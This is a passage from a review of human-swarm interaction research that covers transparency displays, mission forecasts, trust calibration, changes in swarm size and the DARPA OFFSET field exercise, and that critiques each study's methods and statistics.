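When two people share a group of robots, each also has to keep track of what the other is doing. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) studied this with nine real robots and 18 students, who worked in pairs. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area, for up to eight points. The operators viewed the robots through a tablet's camera, and the app drew virtual copies over the robots and objects. When an operator dragged the copy of an object, a team of robots pushed the real one to the new place. If both operators gave the same robot a command, it followed the later one.

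Every pair used four versions of the display, in random order:

| Transparency mode | What the tablet added to the camera view |
|---|---|
| None | No information about the robots' status or the partner's actions |
| Central | Each robot's heading and current state, and the partner's commands to the robots or objects in view |
| Peripheral | Icons for all robots and objects, error warnings and a log of the partner's last three actions, at the edges of the screen |
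| Mixed | Everything from the central and peripheral modes |

In the peripheral mode, an operator could also reserve an object, which put a red mark on its icon on the partner's screen.

Participants gave the mixed mode the best ratings for the amount and quality of information, and for understanding their partner's intentions and the progress of the game. But for clarity of information and understanding what the robots were doing, they rated the central mode highest, the peripheral mode second and the mixed mode third. The reported tests show that ratings differed among the four modes but do not compare them in pairs, so the central mode's lead over the mixed one is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that adding the panels to the central display helped people understand the robots.

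The panels mainly helped people follow their partner. Participants preferred the icons to the written log and found a robot's status easier to read when it appeared beside the robot than at the edge of the screen.

The added information increased workload only slightly, if at all. People reported the least effort with the mixed mode and the most with no added information, while mental demand did not differ significantly. They found the situation more complex with the mixed mode than with the central or peripheral mode alone, but the overall difference in complexity was only marginally significant (p = 0.092).

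Patel and colleagues found no significant difference in points. Pairs improved with practice over their four games, which may have hidden an effect. With nine pairs, the experiment could detect only a large effect. Even without added information, participants could see the robots through the camera, which a remote operator could not do. A follow-up paper, *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021), applies the same four modes to remote operation.

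The tablets also had better position data than they would with an outdoor swarm. A motion-capture system tracked all the robots and objects, so no positions were missing or outdated.

### Sharper pictures

Extra detail about the surroundings might help an operator more than extra detail about the robots. *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 120 online participants using HARIS, the Southampton simulator. Participants sent drones to search a park and decided whether each low-resolution image showed a casualty. One group could also request a sharper picture, which a free drone had to fly out and collect. Everyone completed two eight-minute searches, one with 8 images to find and one with 12.

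| Result | Low-resolution images only | Sharper images on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 720 | 656 |
| Classified correctly | 73% | 87% |
| Casualties mistaken for something else | 83 | 49 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |

The group with sharper pictures made fewer mistakes but worked more slowly. Both groups correctly identified around 60 per cent of all casualties, with no significant difference between them. People with sharper pictures dismissed fewer casualties but, because they took longer, left more unexamined.

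Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed similarly overall. That conclusion depends partly on their combined score, which gave speed twice the weight of accuracy. A rescue service with few ground teams might weigh them differently, since each false alarm could send a team to the wrong place.

It is also unclear how much the sharper pictures improved accuracy. Participants who could request them did so for 311 of their 656 classifications and got 88 per cent of those right. They got 86 per cent right when they didn't ask, still well above the other group's 73 per cent. They probably requested pictures of difficult targets and answered the easy ones immediately, so their accuracy with and without the pictures can't be compared directly.

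Increasing the number of images from 8 to 12 had no significant effect on workload, trust or how well participants thought they had performed. Participants who saw sharper images trusted the swarm more and thought they had performed better, but the experiment did not test whether they knew what the drones were doing.

### Forecasting the end of a mission

In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) gave operators a forecast they could act on. Sixty online participants used HARIS to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes and a £2,000 budget. They could only add or remove drones, keeping between 4 and 10. More drones finished the work sooner, but each extra drone raised the running cost by more than the one before.

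Everyone completed one mission with a forecast and one without, and half had the forecast first. The forecast was an estimated completion time, shown in a circle that was green when there was time to spare, yellow when the deadline was close, and red when the mission would overrun.

The estimate came from a formal model, a mathematical description precise enough for a program to calculate probabilities from it. Gu, Hunt and colleagues (2023), in *Successful Swarms*, developed the method using PRISM, a program that analyses models of this kind. In the delivery task, it worked roughly like this:

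1. Software passed the current state of the simulated mission to the model.
2. The model represented the mission as a continuous-time Markov chain, a set of possible states with a rate for each move between them. A delivery, for instance, would change "12 parcels left" to "11 parcels left".
3. The program calculated the probability of completing every delivery within various lengths of time.
4. The display showed the earliest time at which this probability reached 99 per cent.
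5. The program repeated the calculation for one more drone and one fewer, so that the operator could see the effect before making a change.

If $T_n$ is the time that $n$ drones need to finish, the estimate is

$$t^* = \min\{t : P(T_n \le t) \ge 0.99\}$$

The second step needs a correction because a simple Markov chain ignores how long a drone has already been flying. A drone that left 50 seconds ago would be expected to take as long to arrive as one that has just left. Abioye and colleagues corrected this with an Erlang distribution, which in effect divides a flight into $k$ stages that the drone must complete in order. If flight time has an average of $m$, its standard deviation is $m/\sqrt{k}$, so more stages make the arrival time less variable.

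Suppose one drone has three deliveries left, each taking an average of 60 seconds, for an average total of 180 seconds. The 99 per cent estimate would be about 504 seconds with one stage per delivery, but about 270 seconds with nine.

Even the better estimate is a minute and a half later than the average. The label "estimated completion time" could therefore mislead an operator, because the mission will almost certainly be over by that time. An operator who took it for the most likely finishing time would add more drones than necessary.

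### Did the forecast help?

With the forecast, participants completed an average of 39.55 deliveries instead of 38.80, and took 314 seconds instead of 329. Both differences were significant. Nearly everyone came close to the maximum of 40 deliveries, which left little room for improvement, but the average number missed fell from 1.20 to 0.45. Workload was almost identical (4.77 with the forecast and 4.74 without), and usability ratings did not differ significantly.

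The forecast seems to have helped people act earlier. Without it, they started with fewer drones and finished with more, which suggests they realised too late that they were running out of time. One participant described adding and removing drones, guided by the estimate, to stay close to the six-minute limit.

The forecast did not improve control of the budget. The average cost per delivery was about £53 in both conditions, which implies a total of about £2,089 with the forecast and £2,051 without. On average, people overspent slightly either way. The display showed a predicted finishing time but not a predicted final cost, and the rising price of each extra drone was hard to work out unaided.

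The simulated conditions also favoured the forecast. Abioye and colleagues removed random drone failures from the model to spare participants the stress of unexpected losses. They did not test how people would respond to an inaccurate forecast.

A forecast can also show where the robots will be. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment by Walker and colleagues in which a display predicted each robot's position 20 seconds ahead. With this display, operators on a delayed link performed as well as operators without a delay. Unlike a completion time, this kind of forecast lets operators give commands for the robots' current positions instead of the old ones on the screen.

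### Performance without a test of understanding

The experiments differ in what they measured as well as in what they showed:

| Study | Task | Robots | Participants | What varied | Direct test of understanding? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtree and colleagues, on displays | Choosing sites | Four groups of 200 simulated drones | 56 | Individual or abstract display | Yes, with questions during the mission | Better answers and choices with the abstract display, usability inconclusive |
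| Roundtree and colleagues, on decision models | Choosing sites | The same | The same 56 | Display and decision model | Yes, with the same kind of questions | Better predictions with the consensus model, no best combination |
| Patel and colleagues | Moving objects | 9 real robots | 18, in pairs | Four transparency modes | No, only self-ratings | Mixed mode preferred, no significant difference in points |
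| Abioye and colleagues, on images | Finding casualties | A small simulated swarm | 120 | Access to sharper pictures | No | Fewer errors, slower work and higher workload |
| Abioye and colleagues, on forecasts | Delivering parcels | 4 to 10 simulated drones | 60 | Live forecast or none | No | More deliveries, faster completion and no change in workload |

More information helped most when operators needed it for the decision they were making. Someone choosing whether to back a site needs to know how much support it has, and can read this faster from a number than from a cloud of dots. Someone working to a deadline needs to know the finishing time. Information helped less when collecting it used up mission time, as with the sharper pictures. It did not improve people's understanding of the robots when it was mostly about something else, as with the log of a partner's actions.

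Participants could do well in the delivery task with little understanding. They could succeed by adding a drone whenever the circle turned red, without knowing how long a delivery took. Half the participants used the forecast in their first mission and worked without it in their second. Comparing their second mission with the first mission of those who started without a forecast could show whether using one had taught them anything, although general practice would also help. Abioye and colleagues report only the averages for missions with and without the forecast.

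The site-selection experiments provide the best evidence of understanding, but their questions tested only part of operators' mental models. Operators could read many of the answers from a window open on their screen. A harder question would be why a mediocre site near the base was gaining support faster than a better one far away. To answer it, operators would need to know how drones recruit one another. With that knowledge, they could also judge when to intervene.

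Newer studies test understanding more directly. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* combines objective tests of situation awareness with self-ratings. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a drone fleet on a mixed-reality sand table, scored people's awareness of the mission and of the drones separately. Average comprehension of the mission fell from 85 per cent with 5 drones to 58 per cent with 15, and scores for predicting the drones' status fell from 83 to 61 per cent. These results compare fleet sizes, so they don't show whether the display improved understanding.

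An accurate forecast can also leave out what the operator most needs to know. If the screen in the factory predicted when the robots would reach the far wall, the prediction could still be correct after the flock split, as long as both groups kept moving north. The circle would stay green, and the operator would have little reason to look for a problem. A forecast of how many separate groups would reach the wall would reveal the split.

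## Does transparency help operators trust a swarm only when they should?

Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator relies on a swarm and how reliable the swarm is. An operator who relies on a green forecast circle after the flock has split is trusting the system too much. An operator might also trust the swarm so little that they keep correcting it when it is already on course.

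*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) follows research on automation in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting a recommendation. People don't always act on the trust they report, so experiments need to measure both trust and reliance.

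### Why more trust can be worse

Suppose a swarm reports that 100 passages in the factory are safe for rescuers, and 80 of them really are. The operator accepts or rejects each report, with four possible results:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm is right | Correct acceptance: rescuers use a safe passage | Incorrect rejection: rescuers make a needless detour |
| Swarm is wrong | Incorrect acceptance: rescuers enter an unsafe passage | Correct rejection: rescuers avoid the danger |

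Incorrect rejections are a sign of too little trust and incorrect acceptances a sign of too much. Now compare three invented operators:

| Operator | Safe passages accepted (of 80) | Unsafe passages accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| Trusting | 76 | 17 | 79 |
| Discerning | 76 | 4 | 92 |

The trusting operator accepts the most reports and would probably score highest on a trust questionnaire. Because most of the passages are safe, this operator also makes more correct decisions than the wary one, but sends rescuers into twice as many unsafe passages. If entering an unsafe passage is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a needless detour, the wary operator does better overall.

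Matching the swarm's average reliability isn't enough either. Someone who accepted 80 reports at random would rely on the swarm as often as it is right, but would make only about 68 correct decisions. The discerning operator also accepts 80, but mostly the right ones. Transparency is supposed to help operators do this by letting them tell good reports from bad ones.

### Trust from reliability and trust from transparency

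Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass studied such decisions in two experiments published in 2020. In one, 32 people supervised a swarm of drones that recommended whether to collect possible targets. People trusted and relied on the swarm more when its recommendations were more reliable, and a statistical analysis indicated that trust explained part of the link between reliability and reliance.

Higher reliability led people to accept a larger share of the good recommendations, but also a larger share of the bad ones. This is like moving from the wary operator to the trusting one in the invented example.

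This is understandable, because people have little reason to check a reliable swarm. If 95 of its 100 recommendations are right, someone who accepts them all makes 95 correct decisions, and checking every one can add at most five.

The other experiment, also with 32 participants, varied both reliability and transparency. Trust from either source went with more reliance and faster responses. But people whose trust came from reliability tended to catch fewer of the swarm's mistakes, while those whose trust came from transparency tended to catch more.

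This probably means transparency-based trust was also associated with fewer incorrect rejections. If people accept more recommendations overall and still reject more of the bad ones, they must also accept more of the good ones. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass concluded that a swarm needs to be transparent whenever people have to take part in its decisions, especially if the swarm is highly reliable.

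This is the most direct evidence that transparency can improve calibration in swarms. But it is only a correlation, which might arise because people who understood the display well both trusted the swarm and caught its mistakes. The task also presented each decision as a recommendation to accept or reject. An operator watching a flock split around rubble gets no recommendation and has to notice that a decision is needed.

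### A more transparent display that lowered trust

Walker's fourth experiment (2017) had a less encouraging result. Twenty-two people in two groups guided 32 simulated robots around a 400-by-400-metre field, looking for 100 hidden targets. One robot needed 20 seconds to verify a target, but five together needed only four seconds, so it helped to keep the flock together.

Both groups saw the robots, the obstacles and the number of targets found. The high-transparency group also saw lines between robots that could communicate, and a graph at the side of the screen showing the swarm's area and its discoveries over the last minute. Walker expected this group to find more targets and trust the swarm more.

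| Measure | High-transparency group compared with the other | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | No significant difference | 0.104 |
| Targets seen, including unverified ones | More, but only marginally significant | 0.062 |
| Trust ratings during the mission | No significant difference | 0.123 |
| Trust on the questionnaire afterwards | Lower | 0.004 |
| Workload | Higher | below 0.001 |

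Walker thinks trust was lower because the graph drew people's eyes away from the swarm. Many participants called the extra information unnecessary or distracting. He recommends putting it on the swarm itself, for example as a cone that widens as the robots' headings diverge. However, the lines between robots were already on the swarm, and the same group saw both the lines and the graph, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered trust.

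It is also doubtful that the display made the swarm more transparent to its users. On the questionnaire, the two groups did not differ significantly in how understandable they found the interaction. The experiment therefore shows that extra information can reduce trust, but not that better understanding does.

The reported statistics also suggest that Walker counted each person's repeated trials as independent observations, as in his prediction experiment. If each person's trust scores were strongly correlated between trials, for example at 0.8, the p-value for the questionnaire would rise from 0.004 to about 0.06. The difference in workload would probably remain significant.

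In Walker's results, the difference in targets found was not significant, and the marginal result for targets seen favoured the high-transparency group. These results don't support the claim in his concluding chapter that the added elements led to poorer performance.

The lines may have lowered trust by showing people how close the flock was to breaking up, in which case they were right to trust it less. Walker did not record whether people relied on the swarm at the right times, so the experiment can't show whether the lower trust was justified. In some trials, he imitated faults by briefly weakening the robots' tendency to align. Neither people's trust nor the number of targets found fell significantly in those trials, so people may have had little reason to trust the swarm less.

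### Trust based on appearances

During Walker's trials, people trusted the swarm less when its robots were heading in different directions. This accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in trust, compared with less than 5 per cent for the number of targets found. In *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) also found that people judged a swarm by its physical characteristics, and suggest they do so because they can't clearly see how well it is performing.

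A related experiment shows that trust can look well calibrated on average and still be wrong from moment to moment. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues had 20 people search for targets with 32 simulated robots. People steered the swarm themselves, let a search algorithm steer it, or shared control with the algorithm.

| Who steered | Average trust (−10 to +10) | Average targets found | Correlation of trust with current performance |
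|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5.1 | 74.3 | −0.08 |
| Shared | 4.0 | 66.4 | −0.01 |
| Algorithm | 2.6 | 55.6 | 0.14 |

On average, people trusted the swarm most when it found the most targets. But the correlations between trust and performance were all close to zero, while a correlation of 1 would mean that trust rose and fell exactly with performance. The averages may match for another reason. Nam and colleagues think people rated the algorithm low because they disliked having no control. The correlation was slightly higher when people only watched, perhaps because they had more attention to spare.

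After the flock splits in the factory, both halves continue north with well-aligned headings, so an operator who trusts a swarm because it looks orderly would see nothing wrong.

People's stated trust in a swarm may not match how they act. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021), 23 people watched swarms of 256 simulated robots in which between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots failed after a minute. Participants could then change the swarm's heading once, and the researchers treated a longer wait before doing so as a sign of trust. Participants' ratings of the swarm's trustworthiness did not correlate with how long they waited (r = −0.01). The sample was small, though, and someone who distrusts a swarm may still wait because they know it needs time to settle.

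A later online experiment, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, controlled for how many targets the swarm found. People were still less willing to rely on swarms that had lost more robots. This could be poor calibration, since a swarm is supposed to keep working when some of its robots fail. But it could also be sensible caution, because a swarm with fewer robots left can lose fewer before it fails.

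### Liking a swarm without understanding it

People also judge swarms much as they judge other people. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) showed 90 online observers simulations of ten small robots searching for a hidden target area. A robot that found the area, or received its location from a neighbour, broadcast the location for a set time and then went there. The task ended when all ten robots had arrived.

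The researchers varied the robots' speed, the distance between them and the length of the broadcast to create 125 different teams. Each observer rated 15 teams from 1 to 7 on warmth, competence and how much they would like the team as partners. Warmth ratings rose with broadcast length, by about 0.7 points from no broadcast to 16 seconds. Competence ratings rose with the distance between robots, by about 0.6 points from the shortest distance to the longest.

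Speed affected how quickly the teams finished but had no significant effect on how competent they seemed, so observers were missing a factor that affected performance.

When Miyauchi and colleagues put all the measures on a common scale, perceived competence (0.92) and warmth (0.74) predicted preference far better than actual performance (0.12). The gap may be exaggerated, because each observer rated competence, warmth and preference together, and someone who liked a team might have rated it higher on all three. The performance figure also excludes any effect that performance had on preference by making a team look competent. Even so, people clearly did not choose teams only by how fast they finished.

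The observers' comments suggest that they sometimes liked a team because they misunderstood it. One wrote that "Robots went to share the target with others". But a broadcasting robot moves exactly as it did while exploring. It travels in a straight line until it meets a wall or another robot, then turns by a random amount. It shares the location with any robot in range, but does not go looking for robots that need it. An operator who believed otherwise would wait for the robot to seek out its lost teammates, when it might never come within range of them.

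In a follow-up, 16 people each steered one robot in a team. They broadly agreed with the observers about which teams were warm and competent, but rated the best-liked teams lower than the observers had. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the drop to taking part rather than observing. Some of it may be a statistical effect, since teams chosen for unusually high ratings tend to score closer to average when new people rate them.

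The experiments show that a preference for one swarm over another is poor evidence that people understand the one they prefer. They can't show how often people like a swarm they misunderstand, because no participant had to predict what a swarm would do.

### Could operators handle a swarm like a working dog?

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust doesn't require transparency. The paper is about opaque AI systems in high-stakes work, mainly in the military, and not specifically about swarms. Wood compares the people who direct these systems to dog handlers, who can't see into a dog's mind but learn from long experience to sense when it is likely to misbehave.

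Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who divide trust into judgements about whether someone or something is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. An opaque system could earn trust as capable and reliable by passing tests in many conditions. People might even call it ethical if it always held back when a target was unclear. Sincerity is harder to attribute to a machine. Wood also points out that people trust one another without being able to see how others reach decisions.

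Wood thinks explanations cannot replace this kind of trust, because they help only people who already trust the explanations, and a misleading one may do more damage than none. Wood instead wants handlers to be involved from the training stage, where they would try to trick or break the system. They would also accompany it on missions and help to find out afterwards what went wrong. They would be responsible for its mistakes and would decide when it was safe to "take off the leash".

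Some evidence from swarms supports Wood. In the timing experiments, people learned when to hold back a command, a skill close to a handler's feel for an animal. Some learned it without seeing the whole swarm.

However, a handler's feel depends on noticing signs of trouble, and people seem to be bad at this with swarms. *Detecting Swarm Degradation* (2023) replicated an earlier finding that people are not competent at detecting when robots have broken away from a flock's consensus, or at estimating how many have done so. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues asked people to detect degraded behaviour and decide whether faulty or malicious robots were causing it. Participants' accuracy depended on the kind of degradation. The long practice Wood proposes might improve these results, at least for faults with visible signs.

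Practice may also be misleading when the setting changes. Suppose a handler has watched the factory flock divide around 100 heaps of rubble, none more than 6 metres wide. The robots pass about a metre from the edges, so the two halves are never more than 8 metres apart. They can still sense each other, and cohesion brings them back together every time. If there are no failures in $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is

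$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 trials, this limit is about 3 per cent, so the handler has good reason to trust the flock to rejoin. Then the flock meets a heap 16 metres wide and splits into halves 18 metres apart. The robots' range is only 10 metres, so the halves stay apart. The 3 per cent limit applies only to heaps like those in the trials. The handler also sees no gradual decline as a warning, because cohesion between the halves disappears as soon as the gap exceeds 10 metres. A handler who knew the robots' range could have predicted the failure.

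A change in the swarm's size causes a similar problem. Unlike a dog, a swarm can become ten times bigger between missions. A change of direction passes from neighbour to neighbour, so it may take much longer to cross 400 robots than 40. An operator who had learned how long to wait with the smaller swarm might interrupt the larger one too early. Nguyen and colleagues describe well-designed swarms as performing almost equally well at different sizes, but a larger swarm could still take longer to settle even if it performs as well.

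Wood accepts that the comparison with animals has limits. New environments will always be a challenge, and a fault in networked machines, unlike a dog's mistake, can spread to many of them at once. In a swarm, every robot may run the same flawed rule from the start.

In the experiments by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, trust based on reliability went with catching fewer mistakes. A handler who has seen a system succeed many times has this kind of trust. Wood's advice to try to break the system would partly address this problem, because handlers would experience failures as well as successes.

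Wood also concedes that familiarity may not be enough to predict behaviour without some technical knowledge, and that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, although they could also create a false sense of security. Wood therefore disagrees with the case for transparency less than it first appears. A swarm's handler would need plenty of practice, including with swarms that fail. The handler would also need to know a few facts, such as the robots' sensing range, to recognise when a new situation is too different for that practice to apply.

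## Does human understanding hold up as swarms grow and leave the laboratory?

A swarm can change size during a mission as robots fail or reinforcements arrive. *FleetScape* compared swarms of fixed sizes and found that people understood a mission less well with 15 drones than with 5. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examined how sudden changes in size affect an operator.

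### When the number of robots changes

Online participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking across a map. The drones came in four colours, and one drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. Participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones varied from clip to clip, so Hunt and colleagues could compare, for example, responses to 12 drones when the previous clip had shown 10, 12 or 14.

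Sixteen people saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two at a time. Another 18 saw flocks of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of between 4 and 16. The results below compare each change with clips of the same size that followed no change:

| Change in size | Workload | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up by 2 or 4 | Same or lower | No clear pattern |
| Down by 2 or 4 | Same or higher, less clearly at 4 | No clear pattern |
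| Up by 8 | No consistent difference | Lower |
| Down by 8 | No consistent difference | Higher |

Hunt and colleagues call the extra workload after a small decrease "workload residue", and think that a large change resets the operator's mind. After a sudden increase of eight drones, people made more mistakes than usual for a swarm of that size but did not report a higher workload. Operators who rely on their own sense of effort may therefore not notice that a sudden influx of robots has made them less accurate.

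The residue could also come from how people use rating scales. Someone who has just given 14 drones a 5 may give 12 drones the same rating out of habit, and a much larger change would break the habit. Several participants described relief when the number fell. Hunt and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier strain persisted, but it could equally mean that the strain had gone.

The samples were also too small to reveal modest effects on accuracy. In the first study, each change in size occurred four times in the sequence, so 16 people would give about 64 answers per change. If half were right, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. The paper reports no significance tests.

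The task required people to keep track of individual drones, although people can follow only a few objects at once. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often report a missing drone automatically. Their experiment doesn't show whether a change in the flock's size makes it harder to recognise what the whole flock is doing.

### Awareness and performance on a tablet

Two 2025 papers from UNSW Canberra describe the same experiment with 31 people, most of them students. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* compares situation awareness with performance, and *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the interface.

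Participants helped 20 simulated robots find a target. The target gave off a signal whose strength fell with the square of the distance. Each robot shared the best position it had found with others in range, which drew the swarm towards the target. The robots could not detect hazards that would disable them, so participants received messages about the hazards and marked the dangerous squares on a tablet, which made the robots avoid them. Participants could also swipe to push nearby robots in one direction.

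The hazards appeared at scattered places, moved around, or spread from a single point. Everyone completed a five-minute task with each type, then repeated all three. The researchers paused each task twice, hid the screen and asked 14 questions about the situation. After the task, participants rated their own awareness on a standard questionnaire, which gives the score

$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

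where $U$ is how well they think they understood the situation, $D$ is how much attention it demanded, and $S$ is how much attention they could supply. With an understanding of 15, a demand of 12 and a supply of 20, the score is 23. If the person had concentrated harder and supplied 23, the score would rise to 26 with no gain in understanding.

The main measure of performance was the distance from the target to the centre of the robots still working at the end. These are the median results:

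| Hazard | Distance, first attempt | Distance, second attempt | Robots lost, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 7.8 m | 2.5 m | 3.5 |
| Moving | 2.4 m | 9.5 m | 7 |
| Spreading | 18.3 m | 11.9 m | 4.5 |

From one attempt to the next, performance improved with scattered hazards, worsened with moving ones, and did not change significantly with spreading ones. Overall scores on the probe questions, which measured awareness, did not change significantly for any hazard, so awareness and performance did not change together.

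When the researchers compared participants with one another, better awareness did go with better performance. In the second attempt, participants who answered more questions correctly tended to finish with the swarm closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 between correct answers and distance). The correlation was about as strong for questions about what was happening (−0.64) and what would happen next (−0.60), but weaker for questions about what the situation meant (−0.32).

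This is useful but limited evidence that probe questions measure something relevant to control. With 31 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8. The researchers also concentrated on the second attempt partly because it produced more significant correlations, which may make the link look more dependable than it is. Good performance may itself have made the questions easier, since robots are easier to locate when most of them have gathered at the target.

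Self-ratings had no significant correlation with performance. Their relation to the probe scores is unclear because the paper is inconsistent. The reported correlation of −0.51 would mean that people who answered more questions correctly rated themselves as less aware, but the text states the opposite. Until the researchers correct this, the experiment can't show whether operators know how much they understand.

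### What the distance leaves out

Wattearachchi and colleagues counted a robot as close to the target if it finished within 12 metres, a tenth of the search area's width. At least one robot did so in 98 per cent of the 186 tasks. Half of the working robots did so in 85 per cent of tasks, but all of them did in only 19 per cent. Getting a few robots to the target may be enough for a search, but the 19 per cent figure would be more relevant to an operator who needs to bring the whole swarm back.

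Across both attempts, the swarm finished about as close to the target with moving hazards as with scattered ones, but it lost twice as many robots. The paper still concludes that the interface worked particularly well with moving hazards. Its distance measure counts only surviving robots, so an operator could lose 12 of the 20 robots to hazardous squares without noticing and still get a perfect distance of zero if the other eight gathered exactly at the target.

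It is also uncertain how much the interface contributed, because the robots could find the target by themselves and the researchers tested neither an unaided swarm nor a different interface. Wattearachchi and colleagues point out that the simulation had no sensor noise, hardware delays or mechanical failures, and that trained operators might behave differently from students.

### Two commanders in the field

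The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 at an army training site built to resemble a town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies two people who took turns commanding one team's ground vehicles and drones through a virtual-reality headset. Neither could see the real vehicles from the control room.

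Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a firm yes. On one day, a commander had 91 real vehicles available, later joined by 30 simulated ones, and deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, so the total passed 100 only because some were simulated. Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on it for four years, so their results don't show what a newly trained operator could manage.

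The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, equivalent to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. None were in the underload range.

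More vehicles did not consistently mean more overload, as these six of the twelve recorded shifts show:

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Commander measured | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | First | 9.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | Second | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | 118 real planned, numbers changed repeatedly | Second | 6.1% |
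| 17th, 14:00 | 31 real | First | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 real | Second | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | First, sharing command with the second | 0% |

The highest rate came from a session in a hotel conference room with only 26 simulated vehicles. The shift with the most vehicles had none, but two people shared the work and repeated network failures left them with little to command for long periods. The commander's tasks seem to have mattered more than the number of vehicles.

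These estimates have several weaknesses. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload, which was probably a large part of the job. They instead used an average value from a model of one person supervising one drone. That value stays constant even when the display becomes crowded, so the method could miss overload. Adding it to every estimate also makes underload harder to detect. Stress inflated some estimates by raising the commanders' heart rates. The commanders rated their own workload lower, at an average of 33 compared with 47 for the estimates.

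### When the commander could not tell what was happening

The commander's highest workload on the 16th came seven minutes into the shift, when many vehicles were returning and the commander was trying to work out whether they had finished their tasks or been disabled by the exercise's simulated hazards. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to find out how many vehicles still worked and how many needed new batteries. On both occasions, the commander was struggling to get information about the state of the group that a display could have summarised.

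The same shift shows why waiting can help. Launching many vehicles at once usually left some blocking one another. The commanders normally gave the vehicles time to resolve this themselves, as operators in the timing experiments learned to let a swarm settle. On the 16th, distinguished visitors were watching, so the commander intervened early to get vehicles moving. The extra work overloaded the commander in the first five minutes.

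Communication failures were more serious. On the 17th, in strong winds, the radio network needed several restarts. The longest overload of the exercise occurred as the commander tried to issue commands through the failing system. Later, the commander launched a plan, but the display stopped showing where the vehicles were. Drones of one model began falling from the sky almost immediately. The commander could not start recalling the others until the display was working again, about six minutes after the launch.

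In another incident, the vehicles' reports were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept giving the vehicles tasks. "We were flying blind," the first commander said afterwards. The data the commander lacked was also missing from the records, so the researchers could not fully reconstruct what the vehicles had been doing.

Adams and colleagues did not test whether the commanders understood the situation. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked them to rate their workload, stress and fatigue. The experimenter could also have taken a few seconds to ask how many vehicles were active or which would return next. Comparing the answers with the logs would have shown whether the commanders' understanding held up when their workload was high.

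### One commander is not the whole crew

Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety risks and kept the software running. The commanders said that talking to these people added to their workload. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by another OFFSET team, lists five human roles. The commander sets objectives and adjusts the plan, while a separate operator commands the robots directly. The ratio of one person to a hundred vehicles therefore counts only the person giving commands, not everyone the system needs.

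The vehicles were not a swarm in the strict sense either. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system with a mission planner, a central dispatcher, the commander's interface and the vehicles. The dispatcher assigned tasks, and the commander could send a named vehicle to a particular place. Each vehicle planned its own route and avoided obstacles, and some tasks involved flocking. But most of the group's activity came from a plan, so the interface could show each vehicle's current task and planned route, as in other fleets.

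### Who decides how much the robots decide?

Adjustable autonomy means that the robots can make more decisions at some times and fewer at others. In OFFSET, the commander adjusted it with each command by naming the vehicles for a task, naming a group, or leaving the choice to the dispatcher, which looked for suitable vehicles nearby.

The last option saved work only while the commander could predict the dispatcher's choices. During some shifts, the dispatcher assigned real and simulated vehicles without distinguishing between them. The first commander once had to launch only simulated drones while team members were near the real ones, and a mistake could have injured someone. The commander could not trust the dispatcher with this decision and picked out vehicles one by one, later describing feeling "red lined" in such situations.

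*Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022), a review from UNSW Canberra, compares three ways to set a swarm's autonomy:

- **Fixed:** The level never changes. If it is too low, the operator has too much to do. If it is too high, the operator may have too little to do, lose track of the situation and gradually lose skills.
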